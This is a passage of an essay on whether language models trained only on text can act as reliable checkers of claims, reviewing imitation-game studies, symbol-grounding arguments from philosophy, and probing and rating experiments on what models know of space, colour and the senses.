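The rules helped him, because the organisers banned mathematical questions and edited the answers to remove obvious marks of style. Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, a review of a book by Collins and Evans, objects that a single mathematical problem would have exposed the sociologist. Collins and Evans had anticipated this objection, arguing that physicists do neither mathematics nor experiments when they referee papers. The reviewer asked an experimental physicist in the field, who said that mathematics was central to his work. The physicist Alan Sokal, whom Collins quotes in a working paper, was struck by Collins's skill but thought that more ambitious studies of science would need knowledge close to a researcher's own.

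### Collins as a checker

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports a later test that is more useful here because it also measured how well people could mark answers. A physicist wrote eight new questions, such as whether a single detector could locate the source of a continuous signal. The people who answered were Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his research. Markers who were not told who had written each answer scored it from 1 ("does not know") to 4 ("knows"), so the highest possible total was 32.

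| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew the research | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew the research | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

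The specialists scored Collins almost as high as they scored one another, but his own marking is more relevant to checking. The specialists scored their colleagues 8 points above the astronomers, and Collins scored the specialists 10 points above them. The social scientists with no background in the subject scored the specialists only 2 points higher. Collins had learned from conversation to tell good answers from poor ones, which is a large part of what a referee does.

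The Physics World review also claimed that a physicist from a different field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than Collins could. Two such physicists later marked the same answers. One scored the specialists 7 points above the astronomers, and the other scored them only 1 point above. This suggests that general experience of doing physics is not a reliable substitute for knowing the field. It doesn't refute the reviewer, because only two physicists took part and the answers had no calculations to check, while the reviewer was thinking of papers full of data and mathematics.

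Collins also made a mistake on a question about why engineers might put a future detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape the changing gravitational pull of moving air, and he was convinced that the physicists had got the answer wrong. After many enquiries he learned that his answer had been the accepted one ten years earlier, but physicists now worried more about tiny ripples in the ground. He had been going to fewer meetings and had missed the change. A language model also misses changes that came after its training text ends, until someone supplies newer text.

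### Whether reading is enough

A model may not be able to learn what Collins learned. He acquired his expertise face to face, and he does not think that computers can acquire it. He holds that a language depends on the bodies of the community that speaks it, but that one member can learn the language without having such a body. In his example, a lion cub with the capacity for conversation could grow up among people and learn to talk about chairs, although its knees don't bend the right way for sitting. He thinks that computers cannot be intelligent because nobody can bring them into a community in this way, not because they lack bodies.

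*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) applies this to scientific judgment. Specialists learn from one another what not to read. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper claiming a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked around and found that nobody but himself had read it, because Weber had lost credibility with the others. The paper looks like a major discovery to an outsider, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of the main physics preprint server.

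Collins and colleagues also asked a panel of models to write up an invented discovery, in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses was merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two models pointed out that neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that LIGO couldn't detect such a heavy system, whose signal would be too low in frequency. The models did poorly, but this is weak evidence about AI checkers because the prompt asked for a journal article rather than a verdict on the claim, and no human group did the same task. Judging by the astronomers' scores in the table above, many scientists would probably have missed the LIGO problem too.

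If Collins is right, the words-only argument is about the wrong kind of contact, because a checker of scientific claims needs contact with the people who do the science. It has to learn whom they trust and what they have stopped believing, and only some of that ever gets into print, often late.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

Colour is a cleaner case, because conversation cannot give someone blind from birth the experience of seeing red. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* reviews research in which blind people judged which colours are most alike. Their answers often correlate closely with those of sighted people, though blind people's answers vary more.

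In 2021 Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to name a common colour for various things and to judge how likely two things of the same kind were to share a colour. Sighted people agreed with one another about the common colours more than blind people did. The groups did equally well on the second question, both judging that two bananas or two fire engines would probably match and that two pairs of trousers might not. They also gave similar reasons, such as how plants grow or what people need a thing for.

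The gaps were in particular facts. Asked about polar bears, nearly all the sighted participants explained that white fur hides the animal in snow. Some blind participants said that polar bears are black, which helps them absorb heat. This explanation is sensible (the skin under the fur is black), but it starts from the wrong colour. Such sensible reasoning is a danger for a checker because it can make a false claim look well supported. Telling these participants the colour of the fur would have been enough to correct the mistake, so they lacked information that words can convey.

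Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as alike. Blind people touch and hear things, act on them, and live among people who answer their questions. Kim's group also argues that people fit what they hear into theories of how things come about, and that the text-analysis programs of the time did not. The research shows only that a person can know a lot about something without the sense normally used to perceive it.

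Imitation games show where this knowledge may be lacking. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier game in which Collins and Evans found that blind people were better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. The usual explanation is that blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives, while few sighted people spend much time with blind people.

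Arsal and colleagues' own experiment partly contradicts this. Eight blind and eight sighted people described how they would cross a street at traffic lights, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Then 221 judges read or listened to the descriptions one at a time. Sighted judges could pick out blind people who were pretending to see, with accuracy equivalent to about 63% correct for a judge with no bias toward either answer. Blind judges could not do so reliably. The judges could not ask questions, and the blind actors always spoke as themselves before they pretended, so the two studies aren't fully comparable. Describing how one uses one's eyes is also a harder test of missing experience than judging whether a claim about colour is true.

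### When people have only the text

If physical experience made people good checkers of text, they should be good at spotting reviews whose writer had never used the product. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested this with 288 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant marked 50 reviews of home and kitchen products as "real" or "fake". People had written 25 of them on Amazon, and ChatGPT-o1 had written the other 25, with instructions to vary the length, sound casual and include some spelling mistakes.

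Participants were right 50.8% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. They called 65.8% of the real reviews real, but also 64.2% of the fakes. The likelihood ratio of a "real" verdict was therefore about 1.02, so the verdict was almost no evidence that a review was real. Participants nevertheless rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 on average, and neither confidence nor time spent was associated with better answers.

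Seven language models judged the same reviews and scored between 35.6% and 50%. They caught about 9% of the fakes, against 35.8% for people, and Meng and colleagues conclude that people were better at detecting fakes. That comparison overstates people's ability, because they also called 34.2% of the real reviews fake. They called reviews fake more often than the models did, but were barely more likely to do so when the review was fake. Some of the models did worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1 called 39% of the real reviews and 69% of the fakes real, so its calling a review real was evidence that the review was fake.

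People and models made different mistakes. People distrusted enthusiastic reviews, including genuine ones. Models tended to take length and detail as signs of a real customer, but in this set the fakes were longer on average (66 words against 36). The models date from early 2025, and later ones may do better. The task was also to judge who wrote a review, not whether a kettle leaks. Still, the participants' lifelong experience with kettles gave them no measurable help. Meng and colleagues recommend that shops verify purchases. An order record is also text, and a person or a model could check a review against it.

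### Looking, paying for mistakes and being corrected

A defender of the words-only argument can reasonably reply that even a person at a desk has advantages the model lacks. The person can get up and look, suffers when a verdict turns out wrong, and learned to use words in a world that corrected mistakes. These advantages are separate, and a particular checking job may draw on all of them or on none.

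The ability to look helps only if the checker uses it, or if other people behave more honestly because the checker might. An auditor who visits one warehouse in twenty gives every warehouse manager a reason to keep proper records, but a referee who never visits laboratories has no such effect on researchers. Some models can look too, because they are connected to sensors or databases.

Facing consequences for mistakes affects how carefully people work and whether they admit doubt, but it doesn't give them information. Fining the review participants for wrong answers might have slowed them down, but those who took longer were no more accurate. Blame can also distort verdicts, because a checker who gets into trouble only for letting mistakes through will reject too much. A model faces no consequences when it is wrong, but the newspaper or hospital that acts on its verdict does, which gives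 the organisation a reason to test the model.

Human checkers working at a desk have the advantage of having been corrected in the past. A referee who once spent a month looking for a leak in a vacuum pump may notice that a manuscript reports a pressure such a pump can't reach. Text contains some of these lessons, but how many of them a model learns has to be measured. Past correction also has to involve the kind of mistake being checked for. Shoppers, for example, find out when a kettle leaks but rarely learn which reviews were fake.

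| Job | Does the person look? | Does a mistake cost the person anything? | Has the world corrected the person on this kind of mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the thermometer in a vaccine fridge | Yes | Yes, if patients get spoiled vaccine | Yes, if earlier faults came to light |
| Refereeing a manuscript | Seldom | A little standing with the editor | Yes, if the referee has done similar experiments |
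| Looking up a date for a publisher | Only at another document | Perhaps a reprimand | Seldom needed |
| Judging reviews in the experiment | No | No | Hardly ever |

The argument gives no reason to expect a person to do better in the bottom row, and the results are consistent with that. Refereeing is the hardest case to judge, because the advantage comes from experience that varies between referees and that a journal can't easily inspect. Intermediate cases are easy to overlook. A clerk who checks delivery notes may work from paper all day and telephone the warehouse twice a month, when something looks odd. If a company gives the notes to a model, it loses those calls unless it arranges for someone else to make them.

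## Deciding whether a model's words refer to anything

A referee who never visits the laboratory still has to understand the manuscript. Critics of AI checkers can therefore accept that much human checking is reading but deny that models read, on the grounds that a model rearranges symbols without understanding them. Philosophers made this argument about computers long before large language models existed.

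### A room, a dictionary and an octopus

John Searle published the best-known version, the Chinese room, in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes and passes back the characters the rules specify, which make good answers. Searle argued that the man does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand Chinese, so running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that if the man memorised the book and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know what any character meant.

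In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters. People who already speak a language can sometimes decipher an unknown one by guessing what its writers were likely to write about, but a first-language learner has no basis for such guesses. So at least some words must connect to things other than through more words.

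In *Language writ large* (2025), Harnad describes work on how many words someone must already understand to learn the rest from definitions. He and his colleagues treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines, and looked for the smallest set of words whose removal leaves no circular chains of definitions. Someone who knew what those words stood for could work out all the others. About 1,000 words are enough, and many different sets of that size will do. Harnad warns that children don't learn a language this way, but the result shows how much someone with a starting vocabulary can learn from verbal explanation. He thinks a model lacks this starting vocabulary entirely.

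Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They argue that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English and cannot see the islands taps the cable. It is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it starts answering A in B's place.

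A notices nothing wrong while they chat. When A wants to discuss a coconut catapult, the octopus can perhaps get by with vague encouragement. Then A writes that an angry bear is attacking and asks how to defend herself with some sticks she has. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick and cannot connect either word to anything, so it cannot give useful advice.

Bender and Koller tried similar prompts on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got no useful answers. Current chatbots do give advice about bears, but this doesn't refute their argument, because people have written a lot of such advice and the models may be reproducing it. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a commentary on neonvagabond.xyz, makes the fair point that the story illustrates the argument and was never meant as a diagnostic test. The argument also covers only systems trained solely to predict text, which excludes most current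 models.

B knows what a bear is, but if A asked whether the bear had gone, neither B nor the octopus could tell her, since both have only A's messages to go on. The example of the eggs in the fridge raised the same difficulty.

### Why ungrounded models do so well

Harnad agrees with Searle that a purely verbal system doesn't understand, but he thinks the Chinese room argument applies only to such systems. A person can carry out a program's instructions by hand but cannot become a robot's sensors and limbs. Harnad thinks a robot that could do everything a person can do in the world would have grounded words, and that a chatbot has no grounding.

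He also admits that what chatbots can do surprises him, says that nobody understands how they do it, and offers several hunches. The text in a model's training data reflects the experience of people who had learned what their words stand for. Definitions also connect words so closely that a small set of them is enough to define the rest. A single word doesn't resemble its object ("cat" looks nothing like a cat), but a vast number of sentences together may resemble the world in how they are arranged. He also suspects that networks learning categories behave somewhat like people, who see members of a category as more alike once they have learned it.

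These are hunches, but Harnad's position implies, for checking, that a system with no grounding at all can still give a person true and useful information. He compares a model to a dictionary, which has no grounding either. A castaway who has only mushrooms to eat can learn which ones are poisonous by trial and error, or from a description if the castaway already understands the words for colours, shapes and smells. The description can be useful even though the book containing it understands nothing.

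### Luke, Peano and the ants

Other philosophers deny that experience is what connects words with things. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The same sentence then arrives in a text message from Luke, who is taking a logic class. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

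Luke's sentence is false because it is about Giuseppe Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano. But Luke has read only one short article about Peano, and it contained the same mistake. He couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. So his beliefs can't be what makes his word refer to Peano.

Mandelkern and Linzen take their explanation from Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, whose view philosophers call externalism. In Kripke's account, people name someone and pass the name on, and a later speaker's use refers to that person because it belongs to the resulting chain. Putnam added that speakers rely on experts. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", we take the statement to be false, so their word "beech" must already refer to beeches.

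Suppose developers train a model on the article Luke read, and the model outputs the same false sentence. According to the grounding argument, the model's input is only shapes. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that these shapes have a history that runs back through their writers to Peano. If that history is enough for Luke's word to refer, it may be enough for the model's word too, even if the model has no access to it.

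They don't claim to have proved that this is enough for a model's words to refer. The answer depends on whether the model belongs to the community of speakers in the right way, and they think only that its ordinary-looking conversation is evidence that it does. They end with the example of Izzy, who spends his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns to converse through a text screen, his only contact with anyone. Most people would accept that his words refer to things outside. But Izzy also asks people to get him out, and we naturally take him to want this. His case shows that isolation doesn't have to prevent reference, but it doesn't show that a system without wants or intentions could refer.

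In a related argument, Gomes and Shyam (2024) say in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that earlier knowledge can be evidence for new knowledge just as well as a sensation can, and that people have put centuries of knowledge into writing. This written knowledge matters more to a checker than reference does, though it helps only with questions that people have already investigated and written about, or whose answers follow from what they wrote.

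### Whether meaning needs intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but reject the conclusion about models. They argue that words have a definite meaning on a particular occasion only because the speaker intends something by them. Suppose Sita sees what everyone else can tell is a baseball bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners could find a true reading of her sentence, but most people would say that she spoke falsely, because what she meant by "bat" determines what she said.

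They extend this to words in general. Any set of sounds or marks could belong to countless possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker with one language and its conventions. Kripke said that someone who learns a name from others must intend to use it for the same person they do. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor.

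Mandelkern and Linzen expected this reply. They allow that reference may require an intention, but only a slight one, of the kind a child can have without being able to explain it. They leave open whether a model can have one too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also require only implicit intentions, in which a thought causes the words that express it, but they say that models lack even these. Software cuts text into tokens for efficiency, without regard to which pieces carry meaning. Training rewards predicting tokens. The same kind of network can process amino acids or the brain activity of a fish, and nothing inside it marks its numbers as standing for words.

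Hattiangadi and Schoubye's weakest reason is their claim that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whichever sense fits the context. This is true when the word enters the network, but later layers change the numbers according to the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, which found that these later representations of an ambiguous word form separate clusters for its different senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that information about which sense fits the context isn't an intention to use the word in that sense. The dispute then depends on what an intention is, and details about tokens are unlikely to settle that.

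### Two routes from a question to a claim

Luciano Floridi and two co-authors accept that models often produce accurate text but deny that models do this by connecting words with things. According to *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, models avoid the grounding problem without solving it, because the people who wrote the training text had already connected their words with the world.

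Both routes in their analysis begin with a person who has a question. On the human route, the person consults something people have written and interprets it as a set of claims about the world. On the other route, the person prompts a model trained on human writing and interprets its output as another set of claims. In both cases, the person takes the final step of turning words into claims.

The model's route succeeds if it yields only claims that the human route would also have yielded. Suppose someone asks what photosynthesis needs, and the human route gives light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" succeeds, although it is incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails. A refusal to answer always succeeds because it contains no claims.

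This standard, like the engineers' sense of "grounded", measures faithfulness to a text, not truth. A shop's chatbot that correctly answers a programming question fails it if the shop's documents don't cover programming.

The analysis also has an arrow that runs directly from the person to the world and represents experience. The model's route has no such arrow, and Floridi and his co-authors regard this as the basic difference. But the human route they compare with the model's doesn't use the arrow either. Someone who looks up photosynthesis in a textbook relies on what other people found out, just as the editor with the reference book does.

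They would answer that this reader has felt sunlight and watered plants, and that other people can hold the reader responsible for a claim. These are advantages of human checkers, but they don't show that a model has no contact with the facts. The paper itself says that models have "mediated access" to information about the world.

Floridi and his co-authors treat search results, sensor data and images alike as more content for the model to process. This may be a good reason to deny that a model with a camera has experiences, but the camera's pictures still carry information about what was in front of the lens.

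### Language without grounding

In *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026), the cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz denies that human words are grounded, which the positions so far all assume. He imagines that archaeologists dig up clay tablets in an unknown script, and that someone finds an algorithm that correctly predicts the right side of each tablet from the left. We would still want to know what the symbols mean. Barenholtz compares the internet to the tablets and a language model to the algorithm. In the model, he argues, the word "red" has only a position near "orange", "blood" and "firetruck", and "there is no content at the address". Yet a system built from such positions can learn to talk. He concludes that human words work in much the same way, producing further words, mental images and coordinated action without standing for pieces of reality.

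The success of models shows that text contains enough structure for a system to continue it well, but it doesn't support the essay's conclusion that people speak by using only that structure. Phillip Hart, a reader commenting on the essay, objects that children hear their parents use "mummy" and "daddy" for particular people, and that the patterns in language grew out of such uses.

Even if Barenholtz is right, people and models still differ in what reaches them. Another reader, John Bishop, summarises his view as that a statement's meaning includes the perceptions it leads people to expect. If I tell you there is a chair in the living room, you can go in and find that there isn't one. Statements can therefore still pass or fail this test, but a chatbot with no camera can't carry it out.

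### What each position implies for checking

Barenholtz's tablets also show how much checking is possible without meaning. Suppose the left side of each tablet lists deliveries of grain and the right side gives the total, although nobody alive knows this. Wherever a scribe added wrongly, the algorithm's prediction would differ from the tablet, so the algorithm would find arithmetic mistakes in a language no one can read. It would miss a delivery the scribe invented if he included it in the total.

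Luke shows the opposite. Mandelkern and Linzen chose him because his word refers to Peano, but he would be hopeless at checking who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He would pass the false claim that Peano did, because he read it in an article and has no other information. If the article had named someone else, he would have passed that claim instead. So proving that a model's words refer would not show that its verdicts are any good.

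The likelihood ratio is more informative to someone reading a verdict, and it doesn't depend on meaning. In an invented example, a library tests a model on 200 publication dates from its catalogue, of which staff have already found 160 to be right and 40 wrong. The model outputs "correct" for 144 of the right dates (90%) and 8 of the wrong ones (20%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.5. For similar dates, an output of "correct" raises the chance that a date is right from 80% to about 95%. If the library's software showed a green light instead of the word "correct", the light would raise the chance by the same amount, although nobody thinks a light intends anything.

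The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished two kinds of meaning in 1957. When a doctor says that certain spots mean measles, the spots are a sign of the disease, and nobody intends anything by them. When a person says "he has measles", the speaker means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument is about the speaker's kind of meaning. A verdict can be evidence if it is a sign like the spots or the thermometer reading discussed earlier, even if it is sometimes wrong.

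Hattiangadi and Schoubye themselves say something similar. They think readers treat a model's output as though a competent speaker had produced it, and so give it what they call "ersatz meaning". If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the model outputs that bats can, you naturally take "bat" to mean the animal, and you may learn something true.

They also have a thought experiment that seems to count against the model. In it, a community's language has the same grammar as English but quite different meanings, and its texts have the same statistical patterns as ours. A model trained on those texts would have the same weights and give the same outputs as one trained on our texts, so its outputs don't depend on what the words mean.

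The experiment changes what the texts mean without changing the texts. To find out whether facts can affect a model's verdict, we should instead change the facts and keep the language the same. If water boiled at 90 °C at sea level, English speakers would have written different textbooks. Training on those books would have produced different weights, and the model would probably have rejected the claim that water boils at 100 °C. The boiling point would have affected the verdict through the people who measured it and wrote it down, whatever the model means by its words, if anything.

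### What the sceptic can still claim

A sceptic can accept all this and still say that a model's verdict isn't testimony. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree, and they ask whether people who mistake the output for an assertion are justified in relying on it. A library that has run the trial doesn't need to make that mistake, because it relies on the model's record in the trial. That record covers publication dates but not authors' names.

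The sceptic also has a point about vague verdicts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example of Malik, a five-year-old who is 130 cm tall. "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Suppose a model checks a child's prescription and outputs "the dose is quite high". If the model has no intention behind the words, nothing determines whether the comparison is with doses for children or for adults, and a nurse may assume the wrong one. The nurse could ask a colleague what they meant, but can't rely on a model's explanation of its own output. It is safer to ask the model whether the dose exceeds a stated number of milligrams for a child of a stated weight.

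Someone also has to supply the interpretation. For Harnad and for Floridi and his co-authors, the human reader does this, but many verdicts go straight into other software. Suppose a company pays an invoice whenever a model outputs "yes" to the question "Is this invoice correct?". An engineer decided what "yes" would stand for. If someone later changes the question to "Does this invoice contain an error?" and forgets to change the payment rule, the company will pay the faulty invoices and hold back payment on the good ones, even if the model answers every question correctly. A clerk who understood the question would probably notice the mistake.

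Finally, the sceptic can point out, as Harnad does, that nobody has a good explanation of why ungrounded systems do so well. Without one, it is hard to predict where they will start to fail. A model may give the right verdict on boiling water because its training captured something general about heat, or because the sentence is common in textbooks. Both kinds of model would give the same verdict on that sentence, but they would differ on a kettle at the top of a mountain if no textbook described one. We can't tell from a theory of reference which of these a model has learned.

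## Finding out what a model knows of the physical world

Researchers can test one claim in the words-only argument, that a model trained on text has learned how words go together but nothing about the things they describe. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* looks for measurable differences between what text-only and grounded models have learned about a concept. Without such differences, there is little basis for saying that grounding matters to the question at hand. If there are differences, anyone who relies on a checker needs to know which subjects they affect.

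### How text can carry a map

What people write depends on where things are, even when they aren't writing about geography. In an invented example, a regional newspaper mentions the towns of Ashby and Brook together in 60 articles, Brook and Carley in 50, and Ashby and Carley in 10. Neighbouring towns share storms, roadworks and football leagues, so the counts suggest that Brook lies somewhere between the other two. With more towns, a statistical method called multidimensional scaling can draw a map. It places points on a plane so that the distances between them match the distances estimated from the counts as closely as possible.

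The counts don't show which end of the line is north or how long it is. They can also be misleading, as when a single court case causes two distant towns to appear together. But if Carley were next to Ashby, journalists would have written different articles. The towns' positions affect the counts, so a program given only the counts can learn something about the positions.

Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan reported in 2009 that real text carries geographical information of this sort. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) says the early studies covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later found that *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. The method works just as well on a place that doesn't exist, which recalls Schlick's fairy tale. A map recovered from newspapers matches the real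 world only because the people who wrote them had been to the towns or had heard from others who had.

### Reading a map out of a model

Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether Llama-2, a family of text models that Meta released in 2023, represents where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through each model and recorded the long list of numbers that represents each name at every layer. Using some of the places, they fitted a formula, called a probe, that estimates latitude and longitude as weighted sums of these numbers. They then tested the probe on places they had not used to fit it.

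For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in where places are and 84% of the variation in when historical figures died. A more flexible formula did hardly any better, which suggests that the model holds this information in a simple form. But the probe accounted for only 36% of the variation in where places are within New York City, probably because people have written much less about those places. The model may therefore be of little use for checking local details, such as the location of a bridge.

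In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model to predict moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal numbers encode the state of the board. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues reported in 2021 that models trained on text recover some of the similarities between colours, as people blind from birth also can.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the model contains a map, because researchers supply the true coordinates when they fit the probe. Suppose the model records only which country each place is in. The probe could learn weights that put every place at the centre of its country. The result would look like a decent world map, but the positions of the countries would have come from the researchers' coordinates.

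To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest, and used it to locate places in the missing country. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than the place itself. Guessing would give 50%. The average was 7% when the country had been included and 16% when it had not. The probe usually put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own and that the probe memorises how to convert it into our coordinates. When they left out a borough of New York, the figure was 43%, not much better than guessing.

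*More than Correlation* (2023) found similar maps in two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Its probes also succeeded when trained on distances between cities instead of coordinates.

Even if the map belongs to the model, the model may not use it. Researchers can test this by changing the numbers inside the model and seeing whether the output changes. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 whose activity follows the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and set the unit to different values. In every case they tried, this alone could change the predicted decade. So the model uses some of its information about time when it completes a date. It might not use the same information when someone asks whether a given date is right, and to find out, researchers would have to test its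 answers to such questions.

### Recovering meaning from assertions

Probes show what particular models have learned. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) examines what a perfect learner with unlimited text could learn. It responds to Bender and Koller, who told the octopus story and also argued that nobody could learn what computer programs do from the code alone. One reply was that programmers write tests such as "assert x == 3", and these usually pass, so the code contains many true statements about what it does. Ordinary text contains something similar, as long as people tend to write what is true.

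In the formal version, the learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and the oracle always answers correctly. The learner uses the answers to produce a representation of each expression. A second program can't ask the oracle anything. It receives two representations and a context, and has to decide whether the expressions are equal there. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ. The learner succeeds if, for every pair of expressions that are valid in κ,

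⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when the second program answers "equal".

Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner can succeed if the language is "strongly transparent", which means that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic is an example. The learner can represent "2+6" without knowing what a number is. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks whether each one equals "2+6". It stops at the first match, "8", and records that string's position in the order. It records the same position for "5+3", so the second program can tell that the two expressions are equal. The search always ends because it eventually reaches "2+6" itself.

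The other theorem is about languages in which the same expression can have different values in different contexts. One example is a set of programs containing a function called leq(), which returns True if a number n, written in the program, is smaller than a secret number M. M may be infinite, in which case leq() is always True. Suppose the learner tests n = 1, 10 and 1,000, and gets True each time. It can't tell whether M is infinite or 1,001, in which case leq() would be False from n = 1,001 onwards. The same problem arises with any finite set of tests, because an M just above the largest n tested would give the same answers as an infinite M. So no learner can represent leq() correctly for every possible M.

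This limit has little to do with lacking a body, since a person who could only try values of n would face it too. The proof also depends on n having no upper bound. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions when the maximum is a million. They also count the learner as failing if it makes a single mistake in any context, but a checker can make some mistakes and still be useful.

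They expect that meaning would be harder to recover in natural languages, but they don't claim to have proved anything about them. In their model, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text. In English, "the dog outside is barking" can be true at noon and false at one o'clock even if the surrounding text stays the same, and they point out that a learner with only the oracle could not observe the difference. This supports the narrower conclusion of the words-only argument, which concerns facts that have left no trace in the input.

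*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea by training language models on an artificial language of logic, then removing strong transparency from the language and leaving everything else the same. The models became much worse at reproducing the meanings, so context-dependence is a difficulty in practice as well, at least for the models of that time.

### Smell, touch and movement

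People write more about some aspects of a thing than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four models rated about 4,400 English words on 18 scales. Seven scales had no direct link to a sense or a movement, such as how exciting a word is or how large the thing it names is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about actions with parts of the body.

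People don't agree perfectly on such scales, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between individual people as the standard. The table shows the number of scales on which the researchers found no evidence that a model fell short of that standard.

| Model | Images in training? | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
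| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short on every scale for the senses and for movement, as expected if the words-only argument is right. All six successes on those scales were GPT-4's. Its improvements over GPT-3.5 were largest on the scales most closely related to sight, so images probably helped. But GPT-4 may have differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, and Xu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of images because companies disclose so little about training. Gemini was also trained on images and still fell short on all eleven scales.

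Ratings are also an indirect measure of what a checker needs to know. A model may misjudge how strongly people connect roses with smell and still reject the claim that roses smell of petrol.

All four models are now several generations old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, ran a similar rating test on 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using 14 scales that included colour, touch and taste. Averaged over all the scales, the best model's ratings correlated at about 0.76 with people's. A perfect match would be 1, and the estimated ceiling for people is about 0.89. Larger models did better. The words and scales differ from those of the 2025 comparison, so we can't calculate from the two results how much models have improved.

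The same models did far worse when the prompt didn't specify what to consider. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns, asked for whatever properties or situations came to mind, and sorted the answers into categories. The models listed more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. The best correlation with people was 0.37, against an estimated ceiling of 0.97, and larger models were not reliably better. So a model may have information that it doesn't produce unless prompted for it. The experiment involved no checking, but it suggests that "Could this step burn the worker's hand?" is a safer question for an AI checker than "Is anything wrong with these instructions?"

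The missing information can also reach a model through people's reports. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o mini further on people's ratings of how strongly they experience things through each sense and part of the body. They measured how closely the model matched people in which concepts it treated as similar, and the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words, so the model was not just memorising answers. But training in a question-and-answer format improved the ratings very little, so the gain from training a checker on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

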